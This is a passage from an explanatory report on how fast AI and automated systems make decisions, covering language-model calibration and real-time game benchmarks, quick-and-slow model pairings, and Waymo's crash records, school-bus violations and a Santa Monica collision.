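Here p is the probability the model gave an option and t is the right value. A perfect answer scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a model that assigns 70 percent probability to the right answer scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, and one that assigns 70 percent to the wrong answer scores 0.98.

Jev averaged 0.349, Luna 0.461 and Gemma 0.474. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, but these three models were within 3 points of each other in accuracy, so most of the difference in their scores must come from their probabilities. Opus did better than all three, with 0.232.

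Gemma was overconfident. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87 percent of the questions, but got only about 74 percent of all the questions right. Even if all its less confident answers were wrong, roughly 15 percent of its near-certain answers must have been wrong. A well-calibrated model would get at most 0.1 percent of such answers wrong. A system that defers to a person only when Gemma gives its answer a low probability would therefore miss many of Gemma's mistakes.

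Some of this may be due to how the researchers obtained the probabilities. They read Gemma's from its labels, asked Luna to write its own as numbers, and took Jev's directly. The method seems to matter, because the Decisions API runs on Luna and scored better than Luna did in writing (0.424), despite being less accurate.

More reasoning made one model both more accurate and more overconfident. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 75.6 percent, but its average confidence rose from 81.4 to 97.4 percent, and its Brier score got worse. Very short reasoning was sometimes worse than none. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7 percent without reasoning to 56.3 percent when the researchers cut its reasoning off after 128 tokens. They hadn't told the models about the limit, so the result shows the effect of interrupting a model, much as a live clock would,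 rather than asking it to be brief.

### From single decisions to closed loops

Chen and colleagues also tested 20 of the models on decisions within a longer task, such as which button on a web page to click next. They used single-step tests as well as closed loops that included online shopping, repairing software and moving a robot arm.

| Model | Correct single steps | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
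| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 65.2% | 12.4% |

Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B did equally well on single steps but very differently in closed loops. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in a loop, as the theory of imitation would predict. But part of the difference comes from counting unanswered questions as wrong. Jev and Vega left about 13 percent of the single-step questions unanswered, while Qwen3.5-9B answered all of them. Jev and Vega got roughly 78 percent of the questions they answered right. They almost always answered in the closed loops, so their single-step scores understate how well they decided there.

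Unanswered questions can't fully explain the difference between single-step and closed-loop results. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model, also answered all the single-step questions and scored only one percentage point higher on them than Qwen3.5-9B, but it succeeded in 26.2 percent of closed-loop runs, more than four times as often. Microsoft made its decision model by training Qwen3.5-9B further, and that training slightly lowered the single-step score but more than doubled closed-loop success. A company that chooses a model by its single-step score could easily choose one that does worse in closed loops.

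Every closed loop also depended on a list of possible actions that someone or something else had drawn up, and in an open environment nobody can guarantee that the list includes the right action. In one task, Jev had to direct repairs to 40 pieces of faulty software. Jev succeeded in 40 percent of cases when the list included the correct repair among several wrong ones, but in only 12 percent when a small language model proposed the actions.

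The closed-loop experiments did not include Opus or the other most accurate models from the first comparison. The results therefore don't show how much a company would lose in a closed loop by choosing a quick model over the best slow one.

### Jev behind the wheel

In 14 of the environments, including simulated driving, the simulation keeps running while the model decides. After each request, the simulator advances by the model's typical response time, continuing the previous action. Chen and colleagues report separate results on these environments only for Jev.

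Jev succeeded in 11 of 50 driving runs. It succeeded in seven of ten roundabout runs and three of ten intersection runs, but failed all ten motorway runs and all ten merging runs. When separate copies of Jev controlled two cars at an intersection, they succeeded in one of ten runs. In Pong, Jev lost every game 21–0. There are no scores for the same environments with the clock paused, so it is unclear whether Jev was too slow or chose badly. Jev is a general-purpose model that never learned to drive or play Pong, so its failures are weak evidence of how well software built for driving would perform.

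### Separating late decisions from bad ones

A company that wants to improve a quick model needs to know whether the model's choices are bad or late, because more training helps only with the first problem and faster servers only with the second. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately by using *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a more capable one.

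The main test was a scene from Doom, a shooting game. The teacher was a hand-written script that was given the enemies' exact positions. The student was a tiny network that took a sentence describing the scene as input and was trained on 300 of the teacher's games. It typically decided in about 2 milliseconds, while the game advanced one step every 28.6 milliseconds.

The researchers then added a delayed teacher. Before each action, it sent a request to the student's server, waited for the reply, threw the reply away, and did what the script prescribed. It therefore had the teacher's judgement and roughly the student's delays. If A is the share of shots that hit, the student's total loss splits into two parts:

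A(teacher) − A(student) = [A(teacher) − A(delayed teacher)] + [A(delayed teacher) − A(student)]

The first bracket is the loss from waiting and the second is the loss from poorer choices. In the first experiment, the teacher hit with 95.5 percent of its shots, the delayed teacher with 86.8 percent and the student with 80.0 percent. Waiting therefore lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points and poorer choices lowered it by 6.8.

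The model lost a lot by waiting, even though it needs only 2 milliseconds to decide. Most of the delay came from the Windows computer that ran the experiment, which occasionally held up a decision for much longer than usual. In a later experiment on that computer, 7 to 9 percent of the game's steps passed without a new decision from the student or the delayed teacher. On a Linux computer, fewer than 0.1 percent did. The loss from waiting disappeared there, but the loss from poorer choices was still 5.6 points.

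Occasional long delays also make a common shortcut unreliable. The shortcut is to pause the game and count only the whole steps that the model's response takes. By that method, the student's delay was almost always zero and it hit with 98.6 percent of its shots, compared with 83.8 percent in the live game. Chen and colleagues' real-time environments use a similar shortcut, assigning each model a fixed typical delay, so they may underestimate how much delay would hurt Jev's performance on a real computer.

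To improve the student's choices, Shin and colleagues used DAgger, the method that stopped the kart from falling off its floating track, with the script as the teacher. On 100 new games with the same delays imposed on every player, this reduced the points lost to poorer choices from 5.8 to 2.8. Adding the same number of examples from the script's own games didn't help, just as extra laps by the expert hadn't helped the kart. DAgger didn't help in a second scene, where the script played poorly and the student already beat it.

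The researchers ran a different test on a simulated production line. Each part reaches a gate 400 milliseconds after a camera has seen it, and passes through unless the system rejects it in time. With no added delay, the student's mistakes cost 0.84 units more per part than the teacher's did. When decisions took longer than 400 milliseconds, both let every part through, so their costs were identical. Shortening a delay that was already well under 400 milliseconds brought no benefit.

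Variation in the delay also mattered. With an added delay of 360 milliseconds that varied by up to 50 milliseconds either way, the teacher missed the deadline for 30 percent of parts. Similarly, a car whose braking decision usually takes effect within 0.93 seconds could still hit the child when it takes longer.

Both environments were simulations, and the teacher had exact information that no driver has. The method also needs a teacher that can act under the student's delays, which is easy for a script but hard for a person.

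### Running a slow model alongside a quick one

A company can pair a quick model with a slow one instead of training the quick one further. Wen and colleagues tested this in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which contains a road-crossing game called Freeway, a version of Snake, and Overcooked, where the player prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. Their system, *AgileThinker*, runs two language models at once. The slow one plans several moves from a frozen copy of the game. Shortly before each move is due, the quick one receives the current state of the game and whatever the slow one has written so far, then chooses the move.

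One game of Snake shows why pairing the models can help. The nearest apple was in a spot the snake couldn't escape. Playing alone, the quick model went for it and crashed three moves later. The slow model had identified the apple as a trap, but it was still reasoning about an earlier position when it needed to move. In AgileThinker, the quick model read the slow model's warning in time and steered to a safer apple.

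With the time per move fixed, the quick model's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, where 1 is the best score the researchers observed. AgileThinker's fell only from 0.88 to 0.50. When the researchers kept the difficulty at medium and shortened the time per move, the slow model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

They measured time in tokens for these tests and then repeated some of them in real time.

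| Who plays | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow model alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together (AgileThinker) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In the real-time tests, however, the game advanced only once every six minutes. The models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, took about 0.047 seconds per token, so each move allowed about 8,000 tokens. Pan and colleagues' live Snake moves every 0.67 seconds, so a model would have to write about 12,000 tokens a second to produce as many per move. The experiment is good evidence that a quick model can use a slow model's unfinished reasoning, but it doesn't show that this would work within a second.

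The quick model also needs enough time to read the plan and respond to it. AgileThinker did badly with only 500 tokens per move. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games, and finding these values required trying several. At the speed of these models, even 2,000 tokens take about a minute and a half. A decision model could replace the quick model, but someone would have to turn a half-finished plan into a state and a list of options.

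### Teaching between attempts

A slow model can also do its thinking when there is no time pressure. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev in six live games. They also had Sol write instructions for Jev between games, a method they call TORSI. Jev's average live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, well above that of any model playing alone.

Sol's slowness did no harm here, because Jev made all the decisions during play. But the gain closed only about a third of the gap between Jev's live score and the 43.9 that Sol averaged with the clock paused, so either some of Sol's judgement didn't fit into instructions or Jev couldn't apply it in time.

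Teaching between attempts works best when a failed attempt does little harm and the next one resembles the last. Losing a game of Snake does no harm, and the rules stay the same. Each customer-support call also leaves a record that a slow model could learn from before the next call. In traffic, however, some of the most useful lessons would come from collisions, and the next child may run into the road from somewhere the instructions don't cover. A company could use near misses and simulated emergencies instead, but the instructions would cover only the dangers that appeared in those events.

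### Turning a slow model's skill into a program

A quick model given instructions must still interpret them during the game. A slow model can instead write a program that plays in its place and can respond in milliseconds. Researchers who call this *program distillation* deny that the trade-off between speed and quality is fundamental.

Existing evidence supports having models write programs for some tasks. When *Gym-Anything-RT* let GPT-6 Astra write programs, the model's success rate at normal speed more than tripled. Wen and colleagues report that programs also helped DeepSeek's R1 in Freeway, where each car moves at a constant speed, so a short calculation can predict its position. In Snake and Overcooked, however, R1's programs did worse than the moves it chose directly. Wen and colleagues argue that playing these games well requires searching through possible routes or guessing what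 a partner intends, which is hard to reduce to a short program.

The result in Snake and Overcooked doesn't prove that programs will always fall short there, because R1 is an older model and a better one might write programs that search for routes and model their partners' behavior. Chess programs have long combined search with quick evaluation, and they play far better than people even with only seconds per move. This works because the rules of chess are fixed and complete. Someone writing a program for the residential street would first have to specify what counts as a sign that a child is about to appear.

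The claim also conflates two reasons why better decisions take longer. The decider has to think, which it can often do in advance, and it has to wait for evidence, which no program can examine before it arrives. In the drift-diffusion model, preparation can raise the drift, as experience may do for a fire officer, and a higher drift makes a decider both faster and more accurate. But even the decider with a drift of 2, which was right 98 percent of the time after about half a second, becomes more accurate by waiting longer. Moving its boundaries from ±1 to ±2 raises its accuracy to 99.97 percent and its decision time to one second.

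Programmers can build in the rule that a child may be running after a rolling ball. But if a ball and a bag look the same for the first few tenths of a second, the program has to wait to tell them apart. Preparing rules in advance therefore avoids the trade-off when most of the delay comes from working out the rule, but not when it comes from waiting to find out what is happening.

### Fast and slow layers in robots

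Robot designers often split decisions between a slow planner and a fast controller. The planner picks the next step, such as "grasp the handle", and the controller adjusts the motors many times a second to carry it out. Shin and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a game that needs 15 commands a second. Their reasoning model takes about 1.5 seconds per response, so they pair it with a reactive model that answers in milliseconds.

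Jev's results with simulated robots suggest how much the lower layer can contribute. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a robot arm, Jev chose each movement and an ordinary program carried it out. The arm succeeded in all ten attempts at each of four tasks: opening a window, closing a window, closing a drawer and reaching a target. It never opened a drawer, pushed an object to a target, picked something up and placed it, or inserted a peg. When Jev had to set the motor forces itself to balance a pole, it failed every time, even though the simulation waited for its answers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a model suited to choosing steps may be poorly suited to controlling motors.

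A robot can also avoid pausing for a slow model by acting in *chunks*, short sequences of movements that it carries out while the model computes the next one. Suppose each chunk lasts 1 second and takes 0.3 seconds to compute. If the robot starts computing 0.3 seconds before the current chunk ends, it never has to wait. But the first movement of the new chunk relies on an observation that is 0.3 seconds old, and the last relies on one that is 1.3 seconds old. If a ball appears just after an observation, the robot may take 1.3 seconds to respond. A car that worked this way would miss the 0.93-second window, unless a separate emergency reflex could interrupt the chunk.

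How long a robot can safely commit to a movement depends on the task. In the Doom scene, holding each action for two extra steps, or 57 milliseconds, lowered the student's hit rate by 59 percentage points because the student had to aim precisely. In the second scene, where the player runs down a corridor, holding each action for four extra steps raised the score considerably. Shin and colleagues mention robot research in which a fast component corrects a slow policy's movements as the robot carries them out, which could limit the harm when a planned series of movements goes out of date.

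### When the prepared skill does not fit

In all these arrangements, the quick model is in control at the moment of action. It may be following a plan for a position that no longer exists, instructions from earlier games, or a program written for different conditions. It then has to detect the mismatch, usually before the slow model can help.

A model's confidence is an unreliable warning of error, as Gemma's near-certain mistakes show. Good average calibration isn't enough either, because a model that is well calibrated on familiar kinds of question can still be badly calibrated on the rare ones that matter most. Treating every new situation as dangerous doesn't solve the problem. About half of the scene descriptions that Shin and colleagues' student met in its own games, with an enemy in view and ammunition left, had never appeared in its training data. Yet in those games it agreed with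 the teacher on 89 percent of the decisions it made while it had ammunition. An alarm for every unfamiliar description would have gone off constantly, mostly when the student was right.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A car that has passed hundreds of plastic bags may classify a street with parked cars and a pale object in the road as entirely familiar, even when the object isn't a bag. The car should treat it as a warning if the object doesn't behave like a bag. The officer who pulled his crew out of the burning house seems to have relied on the same kind of mismatch.

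A machine can make a similar check by predicting what it will observe next and measuring how surprising the actual observation is, but this also takes time. If the car needs 0.3 seconds to see that the object is rolling steadily instead of drifting, it has 0.63 seconds left for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect. Opus took 2.3 seconds to answer a typical question, so the car can't hand the decision to a model that slow. It needs a prepared response, such as braking, and has to start that response before it knows what the object is.

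## Crash and incident records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis must often start braking before it is clear what is in the road, and nobody sits at the wheel to take over. They are the largest test so far of fast machine decisions in an open environment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs more than 4,000 of them in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo reports on its safety page that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

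### How the cars decide

A typical driverless car splits the work among several layers of software, whereas most of the game experiments relied on one general model. One layer turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Others predict where each object might go and choose a path, which a fast controller then follows. All of this runs on computers in the car, so braking doesn't depend on a network connection.

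Waymo has also described a slower model, which combines images and language to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning car, and a separate check on each planned path. This design resembles the pairs of quick and slow models in the last section, except that Waymo's engineers trained the parts for driving.

Remote workers are the slowest layer of the system. A car that can't make sense of a scene can ask one of them for more information. An answer that takes several seconds may help a stationary car get round a removal van, but it is too late to help a moving car brake for a ball. The crash record reflects the whole system, including the remote staff and the company's choice of streets, so it can't be credited to any single model.

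### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

Driverless cars are hard to compare with human drivers because the two groups report crashes differently. Until June 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), required companies to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they fail to report about half of all crashes.

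Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, read the companies' reports one at a time for a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 241 of these, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

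Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas covered 222 billion miles, not counting motorways, which Waymo didn't use for driverless trips at the time.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
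| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The mix of cities makes little difference. If people had divided their driving among the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67 percent lower.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's advantage would disappear if about 139 of the 308 were crashes that people normally report.

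Some evidence suggests that the error is not that large. The companies reported police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 68 percent of the "yes" cases. These shares cover all companies, but if they hold for Waymo, police were involved in about 83 of its 372 crashes. If only those were counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 59 percent below the human rate.

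In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the other vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, 40 percent below the human rate, although the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly above the human rate but too few to support any conclusion.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published comparison covers more than five times as many miles and focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. The table counts crashes regardless of fault, giving the number Waymo's cars had and the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

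| Kind of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo uses methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crashes driverless cars have, summarises two of these papers, both led by Kusano. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections.

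To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because denser areas have more crashes.

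These choices can change the result a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.28. Waymo's figure is 5.2 times as high, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city itself.

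The two sources also count Waymo's crashes differently: Waymo reports 0.67 per million miles, and the IIHS study reports 0.31. The reduction is therefore 90 percent by Waymo's method and 76 percent by the IIHS method. Comparing the higher Waymo rate with the lower human rate, the combination least favourable to the company, still gives a 48 percent reduction. Across all Waymo's cities, dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 percent.

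Neither count is completely independent of Waymo. The company supplies the mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS researchers relied on its crash descriptions, which often lacked detail.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. But these were liability claims, which depend partly on who was to blame, so they are weaker evidence about crashes that other drivers caused.

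### Which human drivers to compare with

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) therefore argue that Waymo's results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The claims study provides some evidence against this, since Waymo's property claims were still 86 percent lower, and its injury claims 90 percent lower, than those of newer cars, which more often have such systems. In addition, emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, whereas Waymo's largest reduction in crashes is at intersections.

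There is no good comparison yet between driverless cars and drivers who are sober and attentive. Police records often show whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. The relevant comparison also depends on whom the machine replaces. A robotaxi that takes home a drunk man who would otherwise have driven replaces a much worse driver than one that replaces a professional taxi driver.

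Many of Waymo's cars carry no passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Of the 33 with passengers, 15 caused or may have caused an injury. If the same share had applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes, or 0.58 per million miles. That would still be about 61 percent below the human injury rate of 1.51. Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, also 82 percent, doesn't depend on whether its car is empty.

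Road type could bias the comparison in either direction. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Collisions tend to be less severe on slow streets, but there are more chances to collide on busy ones.

We can't tell from a lower crash rate alone which ability produced it. A machine that never drinks, looks away or speeds would avoid many crashes even if it were worse than most people at working out what a ball in the road means. The large reductions in single-vehicle crashes and in running into the car ahead are what we would expect from constant attention. The reduction at intersections may owe more to predicting what other drivers will do, but these studies can't separate the effects of attention and prediction.

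### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's results don't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human-driven taxis. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human one over about a million miles. The rate for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was much higher over about three-quarters of a million miles.

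Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into the car's path. A driver who knew she was there would have kept the car still.

Teoh and colleagues found 53 Zoox crashes, ten of which a person might have reported to the police, but Zoox had not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, after the study period, and at first kept an employee in each car. A crash rate for those early rides would therefore measure the car and the employee together. The IIHS points out that, without mileage, nobody can tell how often other companies' cars crash.

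### What mileage can prove

Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to show that it has fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes many more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles are needed.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of each other at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is then e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

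e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Driving 100 million miles without a death therefore shows only that a fleet's death rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles. US drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Lowering the bound to that rate would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), and would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. If the fleet's death rate were the same as the human one, estimating it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths.

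Waymo's cars passed 275 million miles in July 2026 and, at about 4 million miles a week, should reach roughly 375 million by the end of the year. But the 3/n rule applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but Waymo's own comparisons count every crash its cars are involved in, so this one belongs in the total.

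The human rate also depends on what one counts. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary roads in the four urban areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. The table shows how many miles a fleet would need to drive to bring the upper bound down to each human rate.

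| Fatal crashes in the record | 95% upper bound | Miles needed, human rate of 1.09 | Miles needed, human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million | 286 million |

A fleet that had driven 271 million miles with one fatal crash would pass the test against the local rate but fail it against the national rate. With two fatal crashes, it would fail both. Waymo says its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. The IIHS study covered 50 million miles with no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

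Serious injuries are easier to assess because human drivers cause more of them. Driverless cars had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, which gives an upper bound on their rate of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

All these bounds depend on the assumption that every mile tests the same software in the same conditions. But Waymo has changed its software many times, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. A clean record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Boston winter. The formula also works for encounters instead of miles. To show that a fleet illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

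### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop sign to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Georgia showed a Waymo stopping for a school bus and then driving round it while students were getting off. According to CNA's *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety*, the company said its car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

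The later cases in Austin, Texas, are harder to explain by the viewing angle. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district had recorded 20 violations that school year by 1 December. Schools in Atlanta knew of six more violations. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

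Waymo said that it had found the software problem and installed updates by 17 November. Three days later, the district asked the company to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off school buses, but Waymo refused. On 1 December, another of its cars passed a bus while students were boarding. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) quotes the district's police chief as saying that the bus's red lights had been flashing for almost a minute.

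The car had far more time than it needed, so a faster computer would not have prevented that violation. Several of the cars first slowed or stopped, then moved off too early. Driving slowly round a stopped vehicle is often right, for instance when a delivery van blocks the lane, but the flashing lights on the bus mean that children may cross in front of it, so a driver has to wait even if the road looks clear.

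In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which in driverless cars can usually be fixed with a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 of Waymo's cars to find out whether the update had worked. The agency did so because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

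Neither statement gives a rate. The period after the update is longer than the one before, and Waymo's cars drove many more miles in it, so more violations don't necessarily mean that the cars got worse. A lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations either, and fewer school buses run while schools are closed for the summer. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and what caused the violations. At least one, on 12 January 2026, followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Waymo claimed in 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the number of violations alone can't confirm that.

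### Visible obstacles and closed roads

Waymo's cars had failed before in situations that look simple to people. In July 2025, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation prompted by 22 reports. The incidents it investigated included minor collisions "with clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo had issued two recalls by the time the investigation closed. The sensors detect objects well, but the software also has to work out whether the car can drive through or over them.

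Roadworks present the opposite problem, because a lane may be empty but closed. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 over a software defect that let its cars enter road sections closed for construction. It adds that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's motorways in November 2026 after similar incidents. The Reuters report on the school-bus query, from the same month, doesn't mention the ban. The ban should count as unconfirmed, because a decision by a Californian agency needs better support than one foreign news site.

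Few of these failures affect the crash statistics, because there is usually no crash to report when a car passes a school bus without touching anyone, enters an empty construction site or blocks a junction. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that company safety dashboards can work as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. His criticism doesn't undermine the injury figures, but it shows that they measure only part of what a city would want to know before letting these cars onto its streets.

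### The collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a situation much like the one with the ball happened near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. It also said that, according to its model of human driving, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

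If both had braked at 8 metres per second every second, as in the street example, the car would have needed about 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph and the modelled driver about 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph. The car must therefore have started braking 2 metres earlier, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. That would have made a large difference, because a vehicle has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. This is a plausible example of a machine's speed reducing an injury, but the human result comes from Waymo's own model, and real drivers vary a lot.

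Critics object that the comparison assumes the imaginary driver was going as fast as the car when the child appeared. A careful person might already have slowed down, because children were arriving at the school and parked vehicles blocked the view. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for these conditions.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking at a given strength over a given distance reduces the square of a vehicle's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Here, that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253. A car traveling at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped just before reaching the child, even if it had begun braking at the same point on the road. With the same response time, it would have begun braking slightly farther from the child. This assumes that the child would have been in the same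 place when the slower car arrived.

So Waymo's claim and the criticism may both be right. The car may have responded sooner than an attentive person would have, but only after approaching the school at a speed a careful person would have considered too fast. The response took a fraction of a second, but the software had much longer to choose the approach speed. That choice depended on recognising what a school, arriving children and parked vehicles together imply.

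### One error in thousands of cars

A good average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide serious mistakes that most people would find obvious. By December 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 26 school-bus violations by Waymo's cars. If every one had injured a child, Waymo would have had 209 injury crashes by June 2026 instead of 183, and its reduction from the 1,024 it expects of human drivers would have been 80 percent instead of 82.

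Errors in a fleet also cluster differently from human ones. Suppose that cars encounter stopped school buses 10,000 times a year. If human drivers pass illegally 1 percent of the time, there will be about 100 violations, scattered across the city. Suppose instead that software drives the cars and makes no mistakes except at one bus stop, where a bend hides the flashing lights and it always fails. If that stop accounts for 1 percent of the encounters, there will again be 100 violations, all at that stop. The children who use it will face 100 times the risk they would with human drivers, although the city's average is unchanged.

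Clustering also makes the error easier to find and remove. A school with a camera on its bus would probably notice the pattern within weeks, and the company could correct every car with one update, which is impossible with 100 careless drivers. But a failed update fails in every car with the same software, and a new version can introduce an error into thousands of cars overnight.

Identical cars can also fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at traffic lights that had gone out, and some blocked junctions. Stopping is a sensible default for a single car that can't handle a situation, since other traffic can usually get round it. But when dozens of cars stop at once, they can block the roads that ambulances and fire engines need.

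## Records of narrow automatic systems that act faster than people

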